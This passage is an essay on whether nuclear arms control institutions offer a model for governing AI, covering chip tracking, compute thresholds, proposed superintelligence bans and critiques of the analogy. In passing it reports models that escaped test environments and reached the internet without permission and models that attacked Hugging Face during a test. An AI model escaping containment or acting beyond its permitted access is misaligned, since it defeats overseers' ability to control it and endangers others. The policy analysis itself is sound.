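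The standards would cover only catastrophic dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Each country would continue to regulate models without dangerous capabilities under its own law. A central organisation would issue the standards, and members would enforce them at home. Its experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips.

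The threat of expulsion depends on who makes the chips. O'Keefe calculates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make them. O'Keefe admits that the scheme would be much weaker if China built its own independent chip industry and stayed out.

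Emery-Xu and colleagues call their proposal "NPT+". A few major powers would develop the most advanced AI and keep others from acquiring it. They would agree on norms for using it and compensate everybody else. One form of compensation would be letting people in other countries use a model over the internet while its owner kept the weights.

Emery-Xu and colleagues favour NPT+ partly because it requires less of powerful states. Governments can track goods crossing a border more easily than they can watch what happens inside a rival's laboratories. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. Powerful states also like rules that protect their lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They do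 not claim that NPT+ is best in every future, and they think it is too soon to choose among NPT+, strict verification, and a single international project with a monopoly.

Under O'Keefe's scheme, all members, including the United States, would follow the same safety standards. Under NPT+, the major powers would accept norms for use and perhaps disclose their military doctrines, but would keep wide freedom to develop AI. Neither scheme includes a counterpart to the NPT's promise of disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons regard disarmament as what they were promised in return for joining the NPT, and the parties still argue over it at every review conference.

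That omission strengthens the main objection to both, that they would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if only some nations may hold the most advanced AI, there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". The division would also harm the have-nots more than the nuclear one does. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have hospitals, factories and an electricity supply as good as anyone's, but it might fall behind in all of these without its own advanced AI.

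Defenders of the schemes reply that benefits can make up for this, but benefits that both sides will trust are hard to design. O'Keefe worries that a state might accept chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. Providing access over the internet removes that danger because the provider can cut it off, but the recipient then has to worry about losing access. A government that had given up its own programme in return for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have been left with neither when the US government barred foreigners from using it in June 2026. Suppliers could make their promise of access somewhat more credible by placing data centres in recipient countries under joint control, although this would bring back the risk that a recipient leaves the agreement and keeps the hardware.

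Export clubs also tend to loosen their controls, because excluded countries want the technology and companies in member countries want to sell it. During the Cold War, Western states strictly controlled exports to the communist bloc through a committee known as CoCom. After the Soviet threat ended, they replaced it with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw the surprising but plausible lesson that non-proliferation may take more work to maintain as the danger appears to shrink.

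Nobody yet knows whether the incentive to race in AI would ever level off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead added little, and they could safely agree on limits. If each improvement in AI continued to bring a large military advantage, the major powers would never reach a similar point, and their norms for using AI would be under constant strain.

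The weaknesses O'Keefe identifies in his scheme include money, which arms control bodies have always lacked, and the role of governments. The scheme works best when private companies build AI and states regulate them honestly. A state building advanced AI for its own armed forces would have to police itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) is more sceptical. It considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities, and its alternatives include an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. A cartel is also a club, so the same objection about those left outside applies.

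### Chips in the place of uranium

All these designs depend on counting something. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, so most authors choose chips. An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the fullest comparison between chips and uranium. Uranium is mined and then enriched into reactor fuel or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Strictly speaking, a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, and a data centre is like the enrichment plant.

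Uranium enrichment and the largest AI training runs are both slow, expensive and hard to hide. Governments already track uranium with serial numbers, export licences and inspections, and could track advanced chips in similar ways. Chips may be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company worldwide. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of nuclear exporting countries.

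Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the differences between AI and nuclear technology. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and the many IAEA techniques that rely on radiation do not work on them. Trained models are a bigger problem. Leaked weapon designs have seldom been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs fissile material, but somebody who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training and run the model on far fewer chips. A register of chips therefore does little to contain a model once its developer has published the weights.

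Another difference is that a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers find ways to get the same result with less computing. A compute threshold is the number of operations, or single calculations, used in training above which a rule applies. Belfield gives 10²⁶ as the figure that had emerged as a standard. Suppose governments chose it because they had found that a model trained with that much computing could do something dangerous. If developers become 3 times more efficient each year, then after three years they need 10²⁶ divided by 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, to train an equally dangerous model. If they become 6 times more efficient each year, they need 10²⁶ divided by 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³. In both cases the model would fall far below the threshold, and its developer would not have to tell anyone about it.

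The rate of algorithmic progress in AI is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many different tests on one scale, found faster progress than earlier work, though its result is broadly consistent with that work. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter that gives its author's own views, cites published estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

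The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how the data are averaged. Its author expects about 20 times in the coming year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. A high figure strengthens MIRI's case for acting soon, but the paper's range overlaps almost completely with Epoch AI's.

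The table applies some of these rates to the same threshold. The last column assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading 2023 chip achieves in practice.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 times (low end, Epoch AI) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
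| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 10 times (best guess, Epoch AI) | 10²³ | 32 |
| 50 times (high end, Epoch AI) | 8 × 10²⁰ | Less than one |

An inspector could hardly miss a building with 32,000 chips, but 150 chips would fit in about twenty ordinary servers, and 32 would fit in four. The bottom row mainly shows how uncertain the estimates are. It is hard to believe, since it would put the dangerous model within reach of anyone with a single chip.

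The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is more stable than the amount of computing needed for a given AI result. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, since a skilled designer needs less material than a beginner. But that would be a single correction, and physics keeps the amount from falling much further. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it drops eightfold in less than two years and then continues to fall.

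A secret project might gain less than the averages suggest. According to Epoch AI's analysis, much of the measured progress probably comes from better training data, including text written by other models. Small models can also learn directly from large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3 per cent of the computing. If a treaty prevented companies from training large models, small ones would have less to learn from.

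The gains also seem to grow with scale. In one experiment described in the newsletter, a modern design beat an older one by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that amount, though these runs were far smaller than those that a treaty would cover. A project that stays small to avoid detection would miss part of the benefit. Both effects suggest that a halt among the leaders would itself slow the erosion of the threshold, although no one knows by how much.

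Governments could also lower the threshold every year, although the usual plan is to raise it. Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only the few largest models, which makes sense for a regulator that wants to examine the newest ones. A treaty meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability would need a falling threshold, which would gradually cover universities, small companies and eventually hobbyists. Belfield says the case for his scenarios would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on computing may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does. If so, the value of chip controls depends on how governments use the delay.

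### Treaties to ban superintelligence

Some proposals would not only regulate large models but also forbid the most advanced ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full agreement on behalf of MIRI. States would halt work towards AI far more capable than humans until it could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. They would limit training with compute thresholds and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how they are used.

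MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) argues that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. This view rules out NPT+, because permitted builders would be as dangerous as a rogue one. MIRI therefore adopts the nuclear system's counting and verification, but not its division between haves and have-nots. The agreement would be fairer than NPT+ in that respect, but the United States and China would have to give up superhuman AI, which each hopes to have first.

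*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the same idea into legal language and cites the NPT and START, the Soviet-American arms treaty of 1991, as precedents. In the preamble, the parties would declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people" and affirm the need for "urgent, coordinated, and sustained international action". The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration contain no language this stark. START is an awkward precedent for a text about urgency because, according to the annotations, it took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year for nine years, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of almost 20,000.

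Scher and his co-authors believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that new methods could weaken the agreement by making its thresholds outdated. To slow the discovery of such methods, they would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The NPT has no equivalent ban. It forbids most states to make nuclear weapons, but physicists remain free to study uranium fission and publish their work. A research ban would require governments to monitor what scientists work on as well as the machines they own, and a state willing to let inspectors count its chips might well refuse to have its research monitored.

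## The argument that the nuclear comparison distorts the problem

Many objections to an IAEA or an NPT for AI are technical, and engineers or diplomats might overcome some of them. Other critics think the nuclear comparison itself misleads people about what AI is, who controls it and how it might do harm, so that they try to solve the wrong problem.

People borrow institutions from the nuclear field, such as a corps of inspectors or a club of exporters. They also borrow a sense of danger, the belief that AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war and that governments should treat it accordingly. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as the bomb may see no use for an AI version of the IAEA, and someone who expects no catastrophe may still want governments to license AI companies as they license nuclear power stations. Afina and Lewis reject both. They argue that safeguards would not work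 on software and that fear of an unproven catastrophe was diverting attention from harms AI was already causing in 2023. A reader could accept either argument without the other.

### A general technology

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in detail against modeling an AI institution on nuclear ones. They begin with differences between the technologies. Nuclear fission matters politically mostly because of the bomb, and nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry. A few countries can keep enriched uranium and plutonium from everyone else, but AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, yet smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, which may eventually make its own. Even a crude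 nuclear weapon changes a country's standing immediately, while AI gradually becomes more valuable as it improves.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They argue that policymakers who think of AI as a nuclear technology will therefore expect too much from controls on its spread and focus too much on weapons. These policymakers will also lose time, because work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from bodies that already regulate the activities people use AI for. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on examples such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

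Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes the assumption, often made by critics of the nuclear comparison, that physics drew a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses of the atom and that AI lacks one. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. States settled it through political, legal and technical bargaining, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. AI's many uses therefore do not by themselves rule out a line between permitted and forbidden work. But the nuclear negotiators had a material they could weigh, and Röhrlich's history does not show that they could have agreed on a line without something to measure.

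Regulation by sector, which Horowitz and Kahn prefer, also has a gap. A medical regulator can examine a program that reads X-rays, but a developer finishes a general model before anyone has decided what to use it for. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test and did not belong to any sector. Horowitz and Kahn do call for standards specific to AI, which might cover such a case. Somebody would then have to test the model before any sector's regulator saw it, which is close to what Belfield proposes based on nuclear licensing.

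They make one large concession, which is that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a lasting advantage, so possession would be all-or-nothing, as it is with nuclear weapons. They consider this idea ambiguous and unproven. However, MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent exactly that system, so the two sides are largely arguing about different technologies. The critics' argument is strong against a nuclear framework for AI in general, but as a case against banning superintelligence it depends on a forecast that MIRI does not share.

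The agreements that governments have signed give little support to the claim that nuclear thinking crowds out better work. The G7 wrote a voluntary code for companies, the European Union drew on product safety law for its AI Act, and no government has founded an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Nuclear thinking may still have crowded out better work among researchers and officials, whose time is limited, but nobody can tell without knowing what they would have worked on instead.

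### Companies and their governments

Governments designed, built and still own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build the leading AI models under commercial pressure and decide when to release them. Arms control is a bargain between the owners of weapons, so people who have it in mind tend to treat governments as the negotiating parties and overlook companies' decisions to release models. Two contributors to Foreign Affairs made this argument in a September 2026 article, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes them as saying that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

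Rebecca Gibbons develops the point by comparing who makes the decisions. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which worries many Americans. Heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, though more slowly and through users who misuse a released model. Gibbons argues that these leaders face different restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him or her, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while a company head answers to investors. She concludes that oversight must bind every developer and that relying on corporate goodwill is not sound policy.

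Gibbons's second contrast concerns what the Pentagon calls "surety", the practice of keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces lock nuclear weapons away, whereas AI companies earn money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Companies have held some models back, as Anthropic did when it first gave Mythos 5 only to trusted users who could repair weaknesses in their software. But she thinks surety is much harder to achieve for AI than for warheads.

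Governments can reply that they can reach companies through the law, as they learned to do with private firms in the nuclear industry. Hatz reviews proposals to copy nuclear liability law, which typically holds a plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 also showed how much power a government can have over a developer. Recent AI texts address companies too. The G7 wrote its code for them, and nine of them signed the Paris Declaration.

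So the objection applies mainly to talks between rival states, such as those on the US-China incident channel, which works only if companies tell their governments what has happened. Gibbons's own example also complicates her remedy of moving decisions from companies to governments. After Anthropic refused to relax its limits on uses connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Department of Defense labelled it a "supply chain risk", which courts have found unlawful. The company wanted tighter limits than the government did, so government decisions would be more accountable but not necessarily more cautious.

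### Rules at home

The best-known nuclear institutions are international, so a politician looking for a nuclear precedent will probably think of the IAEA or the NPT before domestic power station inspectors. But a government that signs an AI agreement needs laws, staff and access to the models to make its own companies comply. If the nuclear comparison leads governments to negotiate first and legislate later, they may make promises they cannot keep. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of Ankit Panda's podcast, that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

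They think the same is true of nuclear weapons, so they object to the part of nuclear experience that people remember, not to nuclear experience as a whole. The literature on domestic safety that Hatz reviews supports them, since it applies nuclear lessons domestically. Some papers propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers, or a split in which private auditors examine a company's security and public bodies test the models whose failure could be most serious. One recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. The criticism also does not apply to every proposal for an international body, since Belfield and O'Keefe both start from national regulation.

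A more serious difficulty is that governments may refuse to legislate at home until they have some assurance about their rivals. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". In Kluth's account, Washington believes it is narrowly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing cannot ease off without losing. If that is right, strict domestic limits on the most capable models may have to wait for an international agreement, or at least be adopted alongside one.

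That reasoning does not apply to every rule. A law that makes companies report dangerous incidents to their own government puts them at little disadvantage in any race, and the channel between Washington and Beijing is of little use without such a law. The advice to start with domestic law seems right for rules of this kind.

### The nuclear record

People who want to copy nuclear institutions usually assume they worked. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. Today there are nine, almost every state belongs to the NPT, and 81 years have passed without a nuclear war. The Foreign Affairs article accepts this record but disputes what caused it, according to Minval's translation. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and the threat of losing military support.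 Sweden and Switzerland were deterred by the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb, could withstand the pressure, and got it.

The authors are just as sceptical that treaties explain the absence of war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that escorted it home carried nuclear weapons. On this reading, a government that treats nuclear governance as a proven model credits treaties with what power, money and chance achieved, and will expect too much of a similar treaty on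 AI. Digi24's Romanian account of the article, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, put the warning that luck can run out in its headline.

Some critics of the comparison take a more favourable view of the record. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit the agency with helping to reverse several cases of cheating, though not North Korea's. They still think its methods would fail for AI. The case against copying the IAEA therefore does not depend on the agency having a poor record.

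Some of that history is also disputable. The Foreign Affairs article says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, but Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981. If inspectors were missing a secret programme in the late 1980s, the bombing cannot have ended it. The effects of pressure and institutions are hard to separate in any case, because a superpower can threaten a state more effectively when inspectors have reported what the state is doing and a treaty defines what it may not do.

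No one can say exactly how much was luck, because there has been only one Cold War and we can't see how events would have gone otherwise. Hatz reports that several authors who draw lessons from nuclear history give this warning themselves. The correction still matters for AI governance. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the IAEA's inspections, even while they were enemies. An AI agency would presumably need similar support from the United States and China, but the American government currently rejects global governance of AI altogether.

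Even the founding of the IAEA seems not to have been purely generous. According to Röhrlich, President Eisenhower also meant his Atoms for Peace proposal to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military uses, and shape the new world order. An AI programme modelled on it could serve similar purposes, so a country offered chips in return for restraint would have good reason to ask what else the offer was meant to achieve.

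### Harm that builds up

Another objection is that the nuclear comparison gives people the wrong picture of the danger from AI. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), responds to the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that people tend to picture nuclear war as an immediate blast after which everything is over, an image that dates from the early Cold War. Anyone who applies that image to AI will look for a single moment of disaster and miss harms already under way, such as disinformation that erodes trust and social media algorithms that deepen political divisions. The essay also warns that the same all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

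The essay proposes a different nuclear comparison, between AI and nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests, so people could starve far from any explosion. The essay recommends thinking of AI's effects in the same way, as uncertain and spreading from one system to another.

This is a good argument against careless use of the nuclear comparison, but it doesn't refute the comparison itself. The essay shows that nuclear weapons can cause slow and indirect harm as well as sudden destruction. Nuclear winter is also an imperfect match for the examples. It would begin with a war on a particular day, and a government could prevent it by preventing the war, whereas distrust and polarisation have no such starting point. Fallout from nuclear tests may be a closer match, because it built up from many explosions, none of them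 decisive.

The signatories of the 2023 statement did not say that extinction would be sudden. Writers can also use the language of arms control and still consider gradual harm. The 2026 position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* relies mainly on nuclear precedents, yet the risks it considers include "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence to AI systems. Surveys and experiments would be needed to find out whether ordinary audiences become less concerned about present harms when they hear about catastrophe.

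A related complaint is that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. By the time states debated the control of nuclear weapons at the United Nations, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had put the danger beyond dispute. According to Minval's translation, the Foreign Affairs article expresses doubt that AI's dangers will become as clear from the recent incidents in which models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no widespread damage and are remote from most people's lives. The article still argues that the world cannot wait for a worse event.

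Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people active in the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority did not exist until more than a decade after the bombing. An AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima is therefore neither necessary for an agreement nor enough to guarantee one.

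The lack of an AI catastrophe so far does not show that the fear of one is misplaced. Scientists correctly warned of an atomic bomb in 1939, before anyone had built one. But they could use physical theory to estimate what a bomb would require. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of how capable an AI system must be before humans lose control of it. People who compare the two dangers should mention this difference in the evidence.

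### Racing

People also use the nuclear comparison to argue for speed. Gibbons notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both drew on an earlier part of the same history that people cite when they call for an IAEA for AI. The obvious response is to hurry if AI is like the bomb in 1942, when the Americans feared that Germany would get it first, and to negotiate if it is like the bomb in 1968, when states opened the NPT for signature. Saying only that AI resembles nuclear weapons therefore supports the argument for speed as much as the argument for restraint.

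The physicist Leo Szilard's career shows how easily one person can both urge restraint and contribute to a race. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, he urged his colleagues before the bomb existed to keep their fission research secret, with limited success. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building bombs of a new type. Gibbons writes that late in life Einstein called signing it his biggest regret. Amodei has compared himself with Szilard, and the parallel fits in both respects, since he heads a company near the front of the AI race and has urged its competitors to slow down together.

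The United States raced to build the bomb and later agreed to limits on it, so the nuclear comparison can be used for opposite purposes without being false. But the fuller history supports racing less well, since Germany never came close to a bomb and the American monopoly lasted only four years. Anyone who calls for a new Manhattan Project has to explain why a lead in AI would last longer than that, and anyone who calls for a new NPT has to explain why a country in the lead would stop. The comparison cannot settle either point, which is a serious limitation for those who hope that talk of nuclear danger will by itself produce agreements.

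### Uses that need no close likeness

Hatz answers critics who object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. In the works she reviewed, authors use the comparison in three ways that do not require the two to be closely alike.

The nuclear comparison lets writers on AI adapt ideas about deterrence and stability that strategists spent decades working out. The best-known example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction. Each great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and each would hold back because it expected sabotage. Kluth borrows from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but either can raise the risk of an accidental fire. Kluth thinks this describes the AI race better than a contest between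 fully rational players does, because companies are releasing agents that they may fail to control.

The nuclear comparison also supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a study in Hatz's review infers that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws three warnings for AI from arms control, starting with early 1963, when the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive test ban could be expressed as a single number. Panda has doubts about the comparison, but he wrote a background paper for a meeting where experts discussed how lessons from the nuclear age apply to AI. The Federation of American Scientists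 (FAS, 2026) reports that they saw considerable room for policy on AI in nuclear command systems.

The third use of the comparison is to widen the range of ideas people will discuss. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, and American officials drew up a plan for it that would have required states to give up a great deal of sovereignty. Neither effort succeeded, but these precedents make an international monopoly on the most powerful AI sound less eccentric today.

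These uses are real, but they require AI and nuclear weapons to be more alike than Hatz's argument suggests. A failure in one field is a warning for another only if its cause is present in both. The Baruch Plan is instructive because the United States and China distrust each other much as the United States and the Soviet Union did, so the comparison depends on similar politics rather than similar physics. Deterrence by sabotage has stricter conditions, since a government must be able to find a rival's AI project and damage it without starting a war. Widening the range of acceptable ideas helps all bold proposals, including a crash programme to win the AI race.

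Hatz is also defending a scholarly practice, while most of the critics are worried about politics. A researcher can spend thirty pages explaining where the comparison fails, but a minister who says "we need an IAEA for AI" has only one sentence, and listeners fill in the rest from what they know about nuclear weapons. The comparison could well be useful in research and misleading in politics.

The position paper by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, falls between the two. It is a scholarly text, but they chose the nuclear comparison partly to help readers grasp "the stakes and urgency" of governing military AI. They put clarity and practical use ahead of exact likeness. They also cite comparable risks, shared intuitions, and the history of nuclear arms control, the most extensive record of hostile superpowers developing trust and ways to check on each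 other. This last argument depends on that record, which the Foreign Affairs article disputes.

At one point Fujimoto and Benz suggest that a reader could replace nuclear weapons with AI in their short history of the Cold War and see a similarly turbulent story. The substitution works for the rivalry and instability, but AI has no clear counterpart to secure retaliation or to missiles that the other side could count, both of which made limits possible. Fujimoto and Benz recognise much of this, since they list the differences, call arms control unprepared for AI, and doubt that its time has come. Instead they discuss confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without limiting anything. Horowitz and colleagues had also borrowed from the Cold War when they proposed such measures for military AI in 2020.

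Fujimoto and Benz thus adopt the sense of danger associated with nuclear weapons but only a few of the institutions that govern them. This position is coherent and probably the easiest to defend against the critics. Its weakness is that it relies on a comparison to convey urgency. A vivid parallel may persuade readers that a danger is close without giving them any evidence about when it will arrive, and an author who chooses a frame because it moves people should still provide that evidence.

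### Claims that need other evidence

Few people dispute the premises of these arguments: AI has many uses, companies build it, and the nuclear record includes luck. The doubtful part is usually the claim that a feature of the comparison affects what people believe or what governments do, and reading more essays cannot test that claim.

| Claim about the comparison | What it objects to | Evidence that would test it |
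|---|---|---|
| It crowds out rules by sector | Borrowed institution | How officials and researchers divided their time before and after taking it up |
| It hides the role of companies | Borrowed institution | Whether agreements inspired by it place duties on companies |
| It sends effort abroad first | Borrowed institution | The order in which governments passed laws and joined agreements |
| It flatters the nuclear record | Borrowed institution | Archives that show why states gave up weapons or avoided war |
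| It hides harm that builds up | Borrowed sense of danger | Experiments on what people worry about after hearing it |
| It supports racing as well as restraint | Borrowed sense of danger | Experiments on which policies people then prefer |

The experiments would have to test different versions of the nuclear comparison separately. Mentioning the "Manhattan Project" could have a strong effect in one direction and mentioning the "Non-Proliferation Treaty" a strong effect in the other, and averaging the responses could hide both.

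## What nuclear history shows about urgency

Nuclear history only partly supports people who want governments to move quickly on AI. They often cite the early nuclear age, when fear seems to have led rivals to negotiate. Nuclear alarms did lead to talks and proposals within months, and in 1963 one alarm helped bring about a treaty. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to inspect each other's missiles until 1987, 42 years after Hiroshima.

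### From alarm to agreement

| Alarm | Result | Interval | What states obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Baruch Plan presented, 14 June 1946 | 10 months | A proposal, deadlocked by December 1946 |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | IAEA founded, July 1957 | 12 years | An agency with limited inspections |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreed, 20 June 1963 | 8 months | A direct link for emergencies |
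| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty signed, 5 August 1963 | 9 months | A binding ban, except underground |
| China's first nuclear test, October 1964 | NPT opened for signature, 1 July 1968, and in force, 5 March 1970 | Nearly 4 years, then 20 months | A binding treaty with weak checks and important absentees |
| Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed, 16 September 1987 | 28 months | Binding cuts in harmful chemicals |
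| No single alarm (G7 leaders' request, May 2023) | G7 code of conduct, 30 October 2023 | 5 months | A voluntary code for companies |

The intervals depend on where one starts counting. No single shock led to the NPT. China's test is a reasonable starting point because serious negotiations began the next year, but Ireland had raised the idea at the UN in 1958. Test ban talks also began in 1958, so they were already under way when the Cuban crisis occurred. The G7 interval is counted from a request by the group's own leaders. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would make it eleven months.

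The G7 still agreed on its code quickly, but its members are allies, they were asking companies rather than themselves to change, and the code needed no ratification or verification. The first diplomatic steps after Hiroshima are a fairer comparison. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly authorised it in January 1946. Governments therefore took less than six months to set up the commission with a rival's consent, about as long as the G7 took over its code. They failed at the next stage, which would have required concessions.

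### The Baruch Plan

American officials considered international control of atomic energy before they had a bomb. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, and that too much secrecy might lead to an arms race. By March 1946 the State Department had a detailed plan, named after Dean Acheson, the department's under secretary, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it.

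The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a new UN authority to own and run the world's uranium mines and every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, which people then believed was possible. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would keep its bombs until the authority existed, and then hand them over in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

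President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it considerably. He opened his speech to the UN commission by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, perhaps including atomic attack, and no country could veto it. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway without losing much.

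The Soviet Union had plain reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to open its territory, accept punishment it could not block and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and then destroy them within three months of the treaty's taking effect. National courts would punish violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Americans found early disarmament unacceptable.

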